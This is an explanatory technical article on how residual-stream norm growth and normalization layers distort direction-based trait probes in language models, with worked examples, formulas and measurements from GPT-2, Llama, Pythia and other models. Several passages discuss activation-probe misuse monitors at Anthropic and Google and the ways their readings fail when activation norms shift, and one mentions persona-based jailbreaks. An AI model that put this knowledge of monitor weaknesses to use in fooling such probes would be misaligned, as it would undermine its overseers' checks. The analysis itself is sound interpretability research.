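# How residual-stream norm growth and normalization layers distort direction-based probes

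## What a direction-based probe measures

A direction-based probe tests whether a language model's internal state contains a trait, such as sycophancy, toxicity or positive sentiment. As the model processes a text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. Researchers look for a direction in the space of these lists that is associated with the trait, project new activations onto it, and take the resulting number as a measure of the trait's strength. This takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built misuse monitors using closely related methods.

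The probe's reading depends on both the activation's direction and its length. Length varies across layers, tokens and models, so two readings can differ even when the trait is the same.

### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers, stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token on its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts connect. A token enters as its embedding, a vector from a lookup table, and every sublayer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

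Nothing in this scheme holds the total to a fixed size. Each contribution stays in the sum unless a later sublayer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. The stream's norm (its Euclidean length) tends to grow with depth, as the post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* describes for GPT2-XL.

Most current models cope with this by means of a pre-norm design, which puts a normalization layer in front of each sublayer. One block then computes

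h′ = h + Attention(Norm₁(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm₂(h′))

where h is the token's residual-stream vector. (The formula leaves out the other tokens' vectors, which attention also takes in.) The normalization layer rescales a copy of h to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The sublayer works on that copy, but its output goes back into the stream at full, unnormalized scale. So every activation exists in two versions. A probe on the residual stream usually takes the unnormalized one, while the model's own next sublayer receives the other. Elhage and colleagues point out an awkward consequence for analysis: the rescaling factor differs from one normalization to the next, so contributions that travel through different sets of layers are hard to compare.

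### From examples to a verdict

The commonest way to find a trait direction is a difference in means. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, give a typical recipe. For each of eight traits, among them empathy, sycophancy and toxicity, they had a language model write five pairs of opposed system prompts and 40 situations to respond to. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 400 responses from the combinations. Another model rated each response for the trait on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those whose rating fitted the prompt. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in each class, and subtracted:

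d = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Whatever the two classes share, such as topics and reply format, cancels out, leaving the trait and anything else that happened to differ between the classes. Dividing d by its length gives u, a direction of length one.

The recipe is widely used. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of contrast to something broader than a single trait. They subtract a model's average activation when it plays assorted characters from its average activation as the default assistant. Directions can also come from regression. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer in the manner of 406 fictional characters with known personality scores. At each layer, they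 fitted a regression that predicts the score from the activation, and used the fitted weights as the trait direction.

To apply the probe to a new activation h, the researcher computes the dot product u·h, called the raw projection. If u·h exceeds a threshold τ, the probe classifies the trait as present.

### Length times cosine

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them. Since u has length one, its length disappears from the formula:

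raw projection = u·h = ‖h‖ × cos θ

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of the activation. The second factor is the cosine score, which is 1 if h points exactly along the trait direction, 0 if it stands at a right angle to it, and −1 if it points the opposite way. A raw projection can therefore rise because the activation turned towards the trait, or because it got longer while pointing the same way. (If the cosine is negative, extra length pushes the reading further below zero instead.)

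Take two made-up activations, one short and one long, and a threshold of 5.5.

| Activation | Norm | Cosine score | Raw projection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 0.10 | 5 | absent |
| Long | 100 | 0.06 | 6 | present |

The short activation is better aligned with the trait, but only the long one passes the probe's threshold. The long activation has twice the norm and 0.6 times the cosine, so its projection is 1.2 times as large (2 × 0.6). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude, so both activations align with the trait more than expected by chance. This comparison is rough because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions.

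Any activation splits into a part along u and a remainder at right angles to it. These parts have lengths 5 and 49.7 for the short activation, and 6 and 99.8 for the long one. The long activation has one unit more of the trait direction, so the verdict on it is not clearly a mistake, but it also has about twice as much of everything else. Neither the raw projection nor the cosine is the correct measure in general. The raw projection ignores the remainder, while the cosine can fall when a sublayer adds a vector at right angles to u, even though nothing has changed along the trait direction.

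Many probes report the mean projection over all tokens of a response. This is the mean of norm times cosine, so tokens with larger norms get more weight, but averaging makes this effect harder to see.

### How current methods compute the score

Much recent work on traits follows the "persona vectors" of Chen and colleagues (2025), but the follow-up papers do not all score activations in the same way. Karny and colleagues use the raw projection defined above. They take the activation at the last token of a system prompt and divide its dot product with the persona vector by the vector's length. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, leave out the division. Their score for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B is the plain dot product with the difference in means, so it depends on the lengths of both the activation and the vector. As long as they compare prompts at one layer with one vector,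 the vector's length is constant and doesn't affect the comparison. The activation's length still does, but they describe higher scores as "stronger alignment with the positive direction of the trait", which strictly describes the cosine. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also describes projection as a measure of alignment. It then correlates the projections across queries, which removes any scale common to all queries but not differences in norm between them.

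Scores can be hard to compare for reasons other than length. Karny and colleagues found that even after the division, scores for different traits ran on very different scales, so they rescaled each trait to a range from −1 to 1. The activation's norm cannot be the main cause of these differences, because all the trait scores for a prompt come from the same activation and its norm multiplies them equally. The norm could well play a part in another of their findings, that shorter system prompts gave scores of larger magnitude than longer ones with equivalent content. They suspected that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but the pattern would also appear if shorter prompts produced activations with larger norms. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

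Deployed probes learn their direction from labelled data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability that an exchange is harmful. During training they average the score over a window of consecutive tokens, because otherwise "a single token with a spuriously high activation" could flag a whole sequence. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use probes to screen prompts for cyber-attacks. The simplest probe they consider averages w·x over all tokens, where w is the learned weight vector and x is the activation at one fixed layer in the middle of the model. They choose the threshold on validation data by weighing false alarms against misses.

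The identity also holds for these probes with an extra factor of ‖w‖, so w·x equals ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ. Training adjusts ‖w‖ to suit the activation lengths in the training data. Some of the more elaborate Gemini probes first pass each activation through a small neural network and then take the highest-scoring token. According to Kramár and colleagues' formulas, doubling every activation would still double that score before the constant is added.

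### Four meanings of "present"

People who ask whether a trait is present may mean different things, and whether the activation with the smaller or the larger norm ranks higher depends on which they mean.

Probe readings are often used only to check whether they pass a threshold, as when a monitor decides whether to flag a conversation. The threshold is judged by its error rate on new data. Within one layer of one model, the raw projection can work well for this, because the threshold already reflects the usual activation norms at that layer. The threshold becomes less reliable when new texts produce activations whose norms differ from those used to set it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones, though that result does not isolate activation norm as the cause.

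Someone else may want to know whether the trait is stronger than it would be on neutral text. This requires a baseline from neutral prompts, because neutral text may not project to zero. All activations at a layer may share a common component m, whose projection shifts every reading by the same amount, up or down. Suppose neutral prompts average 4 at the layer of the short activation and 6 at the layer of the long one. The short activation is then one unit above neutral and the long one is not above it, which reverses the verdict at 5.5. Sun and Zhang found negative altruism projections both when they prompted the model towards self-interest and when they gave it no such prompt. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may not lie on the same axis as altruism. A shared offset could also put both groups below zero. *Stable and Explainable Personality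 Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses neutral prompts alongside the positive and negative ones, which at least supplies a reference point.

A third use of the word is comparative, meaning more than in another layer or another model. Raw projections are a poor guide to this, since a projection of the same size can be large at one layer and small at the next. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, chose cosine similarity over projection to put different methods on a comparable scale, although they worked with activations inside the MLP and not with the residual stream. Even cosine similarity is not enough for comparing models, because one model's coordinates aren't meaningful in another. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps activations from several models into a shared space and scales them to length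 one before fitting a probe. A single probe then performed about as well as probes fitted separately in each model's own space. Lu and colleagues compare how different models order the same characters along the main axis of variation, rather than comparing magnitudes, and find correlations above 0.92.

Finally, one may want to know whether the next block can use the trait. That block receives the normalized copy, so, ignoring the gains, the relevant quantity is the trait's share of the activation, which is 0.10 for the short activation and 0.06 for the long one. By this measure, the short activation, which failed the threshold, carries the stronger signal. Even a large share has no effect unless the block's weights respond to the direction, and no score on h can show that they do. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore urge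 care about what one concludes from the mere presence of information in a network.

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by intervening on it. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream and watch how the behaviour changes. When Sun and Zhang added three times their altruism vector, the model's average gift in a game where it splits $100 rose from $15 to as much as $55. This is good evidence that the model can respond to the direction, but the added amount may be larger than anything that occurs naturally. Lu and colleagues stay closer to ordinary values. When the projection on their assistant direction falls below the 25th percentile of the projections they had observed, they raise it to that level. Harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to play a character willing to comply) fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on capability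 tests. They had to intervene at 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B, so the result does not show how much any single block relies on the direction.

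## How residual-stream norms grow with depth

The residual stream's norm tends to grow with depth, so the same cosine score usually corresponds to a larger raw projection late in the network than early in it. The amount of growth depends on the model. In GPT2-XL, the norm grows almost fivefold over the middle layers.

### What one update does to the norm

Suppose a sublayer adds an update f to a token's vector h. The squared norm of the sum is

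‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h·f) + ‖f‖²

The last term is never negative. The middle term is positive if the update points partly along h, negative if it points partly against h, and zero if the two are at right angles. So the norm falls only when an update points against h strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that the norm therefore grows by default. In a high-dimensional space, a long series of updates is unlikely to point consistently against the stream. Updates are more likely to point partly along it, because each sublayer computes its output from the stream.

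The formula also shows how long an update has to be to produce a given growth rate. Let g be the factor by which the norm grows, r the length of the update divided by the norm of h, and c the cosine between the two. Then

g² = 1 + 2rc + r², so r = −c + √(c² + g² − 1)

For growth of 4.5% (g = 1.045), this gives the following lengths.

| Cosine between update and stream | Update length, as a share of the stream's norm |
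|---|---|
| 1 (parallel) | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 30% |
| −0.1 | 42% |

Updates that increase the norm by the same amount can change the vector's content by very different amounts. An orthogonal update with 30% of the vector's norm turns the vector by about 17 degrees, while a parallel update of 4.5% increases the norm by about as much without turning the vector at all.

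The shape of the norm's growth over many layers depends on whether the updates get longer too. If the stream starts at length 1 and every update also has length 1, the norm after l updates is 1 + l when each update is parallel to the stream and √(1 + l) when each is orthogonal to it. Neither curve is exponential, because the percentage growth per update shrinks with depth. In the orthogonal case, it falls from about 4.9% at the tenth update to 1.2% at the fortieth. Growth is exponential when this percentage stays constant, which happens if the updates lengthen in proportion to the stream and keep the same angle to it. A total growth factor isn't enough to show that growth is exponential, since a slowing curve can reach the same total.

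### The measurements in GPT2-XL

Heimersheim and Turner's 2023 post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* seems to be the first account of exponential growth in the residual-stream norm. They found almost no earlier work on how the norm changes from layer to layer, although researchers had studied how weights grow during training. They ran dozens of short texts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and recorded the norm at every layer and every token position except the first. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, for a total increase of about 4.9 times.

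The constant rate is surprising because of the normalization layers. Apart from the effect of the gains, sublayers at layers 5 and 40 receive inputs of the same length, yet the output at layer 40 is several times longer. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later layers might have larger weights, or their normalized inputs might differ in some way other than length, such as the number of separate features they encode, that leads to longer outputs. They reasoned that if later layers also gave longer outputs on inputs unrelated to the layer, the growth had to come from the weights.

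For attention, they multiplied each head's value and output matrices, which turn a token's normalized vector into the head's output. (A head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention sublayer; GPT2-XL has 25 per layer.) They then computed the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This indicates how long the head's output would typically be for a random input. The Frobenius norms grew roughly exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the norms of the real attention outputs.

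Only the growth rate matched. When they added up the outputs all 25 heads would produce from a random vector, the total was about five times as long as the real output. They suggested two possible reasons: the calculation ignores which tokens the heads attend to, and random vectors may be a poor substitute for real activations. The real attention outputs also stopped growing as fast as the residual stream at around layer 30.

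Heimersheim and Turner fed each layer's MLP random vectors with mean 0 and variance 1. From layer 30 to layer 43, the norms of the outputs grew at the same rate as those of real MLP outputs, but were much larger. This is partly because the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real activations did. They then searched the MLP weights for the source of the growth, but none of the weight matrices' norms grew at the expected rate. The share of active neurons did rise exponentially, even on random inputs, but only from layer 5 to about layer 20.

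These tests favour the first explanation, that much of the growth is built into the weights. The mechanism remains partly unclear, because the layers where the share of active neurons rises exponentially are not the layers where random inputs reproduced the growth. The analysis also merged each normalization layer's gains into the weights that follow it, so some of the apparent growth in the weights may come from the gains.

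By the formula above, the norm would have grown by much less than the measured 4.5% if the sublayer outputs had been uncorrelated with the stream, and by much more if they had been parallel to it. The updates in GPT2-XL must therefore point partly along the stream, but Heimersheim and Turner did not measure how closely the two align.

### Why the norm might grow

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that norms grow because overshadowing old content is easier than erasing it. To erase a component v, a sublayer has to add −v at the stream's own scale, but it receives only a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't contain that scale. It can more easily write new content with a slightly larger norm, so that older content makes up a smaller share of the total.

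This explanation is a guess, as they acknowledged. Their experiments address where the growth comes from, not why training would favour it. They also raised the objection that training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should discourage exponentially larger weights. They later noted that developers often exempt the gains from weight decay, which would let a network lengthen a sublayer's output with a smaller penalty.

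A large residual norm barely disturbs later computation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes residual magnitude in pre-norm models as "close to free" in the forward direction, because the normalization layers divide it out. This explains why networks can tolerate norm growth, but not why they would benefit from it.

Figliolia and Millidge argue that the norm grows even if this serves no function, because layers add updates that don't consistently oppose the stream. They regard the growth as a defect, since an update of a given length changes a long vector less than a short one. Later layers could compensate by writing longer updates, but weight decay discourages the large weights this requires. Normalization also removes each token's norm from a layer's input, so the layer can match its updates to the stream's scale only on average. *SiameseNorm* (2026) likewise describes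 the contribution of deeper blocks in pre-norm models as diluted.

This could be compatible with the GPT2-XL results, although the two seem to conflict. In GPT2-XL, the combined updates grew about as fast as the stream for 36 layers, but a constant growth rate shows only that the updates add enough length. If later updates were more nearly parallel to the stream, the norm could keep growing at 4.5% while each layer contributed less and less that was new. Testing this would require measuring the angle between the update and the stream at each layer.

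*LayerRoPE* (2026) interprets the growth more favourably, as reflecting a code for depth that the network has learned. Its evidence is that, in 16 language models, the vector of RMSNorm gains changes in both length and direction from layer to layer, and about 99% of its coordinates follow a shared trajectory. The paper proposes replacing the separate gains with one shared set, which a few depth-dependent numbers rotate and scale. The pattern in the gains is consistent with a depth code, but it could also arise if the gains merely adapt to the stream's changing statistics, so it doesn't show that later layers use depth as information.

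*SiameseNorm* reports that rescaling the initial vectors from a magnitude of about 2 to about 45 flattened the norm profile in the early layers but worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4. This is weak evidence that norm growth is useful, because the rescaling also made the early updates small compared with the token's embedding.

### Growth rates in other models

Norm growth is common across model families. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, including GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models, and plotted the norm at every layer. They report that norms grow with depth in both LayerNorm and RMSNorm models. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) describe the growth as exponential too, and plot the norms of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct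 on harmful and harmless requests.

Two recent works report the factor by which residual-stream norms grow with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models represent arithmetic, compares the mean norm at five layers of GPT-J, Llama and Pythia. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covers GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, and reports growth both per layer and in total over the layers it analyses.

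| Model | Layers covered | Total growth | Factor per layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 5 to 41 | 4.9 | 1.045 | Heimersheim and Turner |
| GPT-2 small | range analysed | 4.3 | 1.111 | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | range analysed | 1.5 | 1.077 | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | range analysed | 4.4 | 1.326 | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | five selected layers | 3.1 | not given | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
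| Llama | five selected layers | 8.8 | not given | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | five selected layers | 3.7 | not given | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the totals cover different stretches of each network. Compounding the per-layer factors also doesn't reproduce the totals. At 1.326 per layer, the norm in Qwen3-8B-Base would reach its total of 4.4 in just over five layers and grow more than 25,000-fold over all 36. For GPT-2 small, 1.111 compounded over all 12 layers gives only 3.5, which is less than the reported total. The two columns must therefore summarize the growth in different ways. Heimersheim and Turner found that the norm in GPT-2 small grows faster than exponentially, in which case no single rate describes it.

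*Intrinsic Structure* also tests whether a constant rate describes the growth reasonably well. It fits a linear model of how activations change from one layer to the next, with the logarithm of the norm among the inputs, and calculates the factor by which the fastest-growing component expands. This factor is 1.137 for GPT-2 small, 1.107 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.291 for Qwen3-8B-Base, all within 3% of the measured factors. The differences compound over many layers. For Gemma-2-2B, ten layers would multiply the norm by 2.8 at the fitted rate, compared with 2.1 at the measured rate.

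Models also differ in the size of their norms. Averaged over all layers, Gupta and colleagues found a mean norm of 12 in Llama-3-8B and 812 in GPT-Neo 1.3B, even though the GPT-Neo vectors have half as many coordinates. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, the norms of GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as large as Llama's at the same layer, but Llama had the largest growth factor of the three. Gupta and colleagues single out GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B for extreme growth. These findings can both be true, because the same percentage increase adds more in absolute terms to a larger starting norm. Both the starting norm and the growth factor affect a raw projection.

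Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report much larger growth in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*. They give the mean norm in Llama-3.2-1B as 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31, an increase by a factor of about 102. But Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 blocks. They may have counted the attention and MLP sublayers separately, which would give 32 readings numbered 0 to 31, or the figure may belong to another model they studied, Llama-3.1-8B, for which *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) lists 32 layers. The growth would be about 16% per step over 31 steps, but about a third per block over 16 blocks, so we can't use the figure as a growth rate without knowing what "layer 31" refers to. The plot they cite for the growth doesn't help, because its caption describes the mean distance of harmful prompts from their centre, which is not the norm.

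Their derivation also contains a slip. They correctly expand the squared norm, but then say that an update roughly aligned with the stream increases the norm by a factor of √(1 + ‖f‖²/‖h‖²). That formula applies to an orthogonal update, while the factor for an aligned one is 1 + ‖f‖/‖h‖. If the update is one tenth as long as the stream, the norm grows by 0.5% under the first formula and 10% under the second. Under either formula, growth is exponential only if the ratio of the two lengths stays roughly constant across layers.

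### Where the pattern breaks

The first token position is the clearest exception. In GPT2-XL its norm rises very steeply in the early layers, levels off far above the others, and falls again near the end, so Heimersheim and Turner left it out of their averages. They suggest that the network can easily cancel this position's vector because the vector is nearly always the same. The first position can't attend to any other token, and in their setup it always held the same start marker. Padding positions behaved similarly. A probe that averages over all positions will include these unusual norms unless the researcher removes them.

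In some EleutherAI models, including Pythia models, the norm drops in the last layers. Heimersheim and Turner had not expected this, since their explanation assumes that old content is difficult to cancel. They suggest that a network may learn to predict the normalization scale well enough to cancel some of that content. Because of the drop, the final layer need not have the largest norm, and correcting a projection with a fixed growth rate would be wrong for these layers. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* leaves out the final layers for a different reason. In those layers, the last token's activation is expected to point mostly towards the answer the model is about to give.

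Norm growth also depends on where the model normalizes. The original transformer normalized the residual stream itself after each addition, which keeps its scale under control at every depth. *SiameseNorm* attributes the severe training instability of deep versions to this arrangement, because gradients can vanish or explode as they pass through many normalizations. Pre-norm models avoid this problem by leaving the stream itself unnormalized, which lets its norm grow.

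A third option is to normalize each sublayer's output as well as its input, as Vu and Nguyen note Gemma 2 does. *Peri-LN* (2025), named after this design, reports that it restrains the growth in variance seen in pre-norm models. Normalizing the output limits the length of each update. If no update can be longer than some fixed length b, then L updates can add at most L × b to the norm, which rules out indefinite exponential growth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves a bound of this kind, which ordinary pre-norm models lack, showing that the magnitude grows at most linearly with depth and the variance at most quadratically.

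The norm can still grow substantially within this bound, because the gains of the output normalization set the length of each update and training can make them large. Figliolia and Millidge report that models with normalization on both sides still had trouble using their later layers. Gemma-2-2B has the smallest total growth in the table, at 1.5, but its growth factor per layer is larger than GPT2-XL's, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra normalization caused the small total.

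### A network built to control the norm

Figliolia and Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, tried to remove the effect with a norm-agnostic residual network. It makes the length of each update proportional to the current norm, so that a layer turns a long vector as far as a short one. Their first version multiplied the sublayer's output by the norm and was very unstable. The outputs correlated strongly with the inputs, especially early in training, so each layer increased the stream's norm by some factor, and these factors compounded with depth.

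The final version removes the part of the output that is parallel to the stream and rescales what is left. The update becomes

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × α × m × e

Here e is a unit vector orthogonal to h. α is learned separately for each layer and sets the largest possible update. m lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token's current direction, so the update can be larger for some inputs than for others. Because the update is orthogonal to h, the norm grows by a factor of exactly √(1 + α²m²). Training starts with α = 1/√l at layer l. If m = 1, the norm then grows with depth as √(1 + l), as it does with orthogonal updates of fixed length.

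The network stores the direction and the norm separately. Every layer reads and changes a direction vector of constant length, while a single number stores the logarithm of the norm. The network applies the norm only at the output, where it controls how much probability goes to the most likely next tokens.

To test the design, they trained pairs of models, one standard and one norm-agnostic, at five depths from 18 to 40 layers. Each model had about 900 million parameters, used about 150 million of them per token, and was trained on 50 billion tokens. In the 18-layer pair, the norm-agnostic model's residual norm was about 120 times smaller. The norm-agnostic models had lower training loss at every depth, and their advantage was largest in the deepest models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the norm-agnostic design raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.7%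 at 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% at 40. Results on the other six tests were mixed, and the 18-layer norm-agnostic model did worse than the standard one on three of them.

They also added up the angles by which a token's vector turned as it passed through the network. This total rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the norm-agnostic models and more slowly in the standard models, which supports their claim that later layers in standard models change the direction less. The evidence that controlling the norm lowered the loss is weaker, because the new design also removes parallel updates, fixes the length of the outputs and adds the factor m. The models are also small, and the developers ran the tests themselves.

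A design that gives activation vectors the same length at every layer and for every token, √d for a model with d coordinates, would remove one source of ambiguity for a probe. An activation's raw projection onto the probe direction would always be √d times its cosine score, so the two measures would rank activations in the same order. In a standard pre-norm model, the rankings can differ because activation lengths vary.

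## What LayerNorm and RMSNorm do to a trait's component

The normalization layer before each sublayer rescales activations to a nearly constant length, so a trait's raw projection becomes close to its cosine score. The two still differ, mainly because the layer's learned gains stretch some coordinates and shrink others.

### The two formulas

RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then applies the gain. For a vector h with d coordinates,

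RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d) = ‖h‖ / √d

Here γ is the vector of gains, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, has two more operations:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ1) / σ + β

LayerNorm first centres its input by subtracting μ1, where μ is the mean of the input's coordinates and 1 is the vector of ones. It then divides by the coordinates' standard deviation σ, applies the gain and adds a learned bias β.

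Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, describes each operation geometrically. Centring removes the part of h that points along 1 and leaves a vector h_c perpendicular to 1. Dividing by σ rescales h_c to length √d, so every activation lands on the same sphere. The gain stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias shifts it.

Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With the usual default of ε = 10⁻⁵ and 4,096 coordinates, this noticeably shortens the output only when the input's norm is not much above 0.2. At a norm of 12, the average for Llama-3-8B, the output is about 0.01% shorter than √d.

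### From raw projection to cosine

Suppose that all gains are 1 and there is no bias. The projection of RMSNorm's output onto a trait direction u of length one is then

u·RMSNorm(h) = √d × (u·h) / ‖h‖ = √d × cos θ

So the next sublayer receives the cosine score times √d, which is the same for every token and layer of a model. For LayerNorm, h_c replaces h in the formula, and the cosine is between u and the centred activation.

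If h = (3, 1, 1, 1) and u = (1, 0, 0, 0), the raw projection of h onto u is 3. The norm of h is √12, or about 3.46, so the cosine score is 0.87. RMSNorm turns h into (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The projection onto u is then 1.73, which is √4 times the cosine score. Multiplying h by 10 raises the raw projection to 30, but the normalized projection is still 1.73.

The short and long activations from the opening example have norms of 50 and 100 and raw projections of 5 and 6. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, their normalized projections are 6.4 and 3.8. A threshold of 5.5 therefore passes only the long activation when applied to the residual stream, but only the short one when applied to the normalized copy.

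LayerNorm also removes any constant that a sublayer adds to all coordinates. If we add 5 to each coordinate of h, we get (8, 6, 6, 6), and centring turns both vectors into (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). RMSNorm has no centring step, so the same addition lowers the normalized projection from 1.73 to 1.22.

Because RMSNorm divides out scale, a model can rescale its residual stream with almost no effect on the next sublayer's input. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of sublayers that have written to it, which keeps the stream from growing too large. A raw projection shrinks by the same factor, so after 64 sublayers it is an eighth of what the plain sum would give.

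### How the gain changes the input

If the RMSNorm layer in the example has gains (0.5, 1, 1, 2), its output becomes (0.87, 0.58, 0.58, 1.15), and the cosine with u falls from 0.87 to 0.52. A cosine score computed on the residual stream therefore doesn't describe the sublayer's input.

The remedy is to move the gain from the activation to the vector that reads it. A neuron in the next MLP takes the dot product of its weights w with the normalized activation. For any vector a,

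w·(γ ⊙ a) = (γ ⊙ w)·a

so a researcher can replace w with γ ⊙ w and treat all the gains as 1. This is known as folding the gain into the weights. A neuron with weights (1, 0, 0, 1) responds to the output above with 0.87 + 1.15 = 2.02. The folded weights (0.5, 0, 0, 2) give the same 2.02 when applied to the output without gains.

Folding can greatly change how relevant a trait direction seems to a neuron. The cosine between u and the neuron's weights drops from 0.71 to 0.24 after folding. The lower figure is the right one for a direction in the residual stream because it includes the effect of the gain, which halves the trait's coordinate and doubles the last one.

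*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for folding a whole LayerNorm into the next layer. It combines the centring, the gain and the division by σ into one matrix L, then replaces the layer's weights W with LW and its bias b with βW + b. Because L contains σ, which varies by token, the folded weights are exact only for the token whose σ was used. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) folds only the parts that are the same for all tokens and keeps 1/σ as a separate factor.

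Researchers also need to know whether their software has already folded the gain into the model's weights. TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying model internals, changed its default in version 3.0.0 (April 2026). According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), its new model interface keeps the original weights and folds in the gain only on request. Researchers who wrongly assume the gain is folded in will leave it out, and those who fold it in again will apply it twice.

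### What the layers do to real activations

Gupta and colleagues recorded activations before and after each normalization layer in seven models. The table gives their averages over all layers for the normalization before attention. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the norm divided by its mean.

| Model | √d | Norm before | Spread before | Norm after | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
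| GPT-2 XL | 40 | 236.9 | 16% | 21.4 | 2.2% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45 | 811.8 | 5.0% | 6.7 | 3.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 45 | 77.9 | 17% | 46.0 | 2.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 64 | 110.9 | 27% | 49.4 | 2.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 64 | 216.0 | 11% | 79.7 | 2.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 44.3 | 44% | 26.2 | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 12.1 | 26% | 29.5 | 2.0% |

Normalization layers remove most of the variation in activation norms. The longest activation in GPT-2 XL had a norm of 7,186, about 30 times the mean, but after normalization the maximum was less than twice the mean. Gupta and colleagues report that normalization reduces the standard deviation of the norms by a factor of 10 to 100. Part of this reduction occurs because the vectors get shorter. In GPT-Neo, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 155, but only from 5.0% to 3.9% of the mean.

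They describe the gain and bias as changing the norms only marginally, but this doesn't fit all of these figures. Division alone would give every vector the same length, √d. In GPT-Neo the average length after the layer is 6.7 instead of 45, and in both Llama models it is less than half of √d. The remaining variation in length must also come from the gain and bias.

Normalization rotated the activations by 11 to 53 degrees on average, depending on the model and on whether the normalization layer came before attention or the MLP. In Llama-3-8B, the averages were 20 and 25 degrees. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which has no centring or bias. Dividing a vector by its RMS doesn't change its direction, so the gain causes all of the rotation in these models.

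A 20-degree rotation could change a trait reading substantially. An activation with a cosine score of 0.10 is about 84 degrees from the trait direction, so the rotation could, at the extremes, change its cosine to −0.25 or 0.43. A rotation unrelated to the trait would leave the cosine at about 0.09. A researcher has to apply the layer's actual gains to measure the effect on a particular trait.

Centring seems to matter much less. In six of the seven models, activations were almost at right angles to the vector of ones before normalization, with average angles between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees, so centring removed little. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at about 101 degrees. At that angle, the component along the vector of ones is a fifth as long as the activation, but removing it shortens the activation by only 2%. Centring matters more if the trait direction has a component along the vector of ones,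 because LayerNorm removes that component, while a probe on the residual stream still includes it.

In the published version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm. In the largest models, the angles to the vector of ones and to two randomly chosen vectors all averaged 90 degrees at every checkpoint they tested. They conclude that centring is redundant during training and afterwards, though they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

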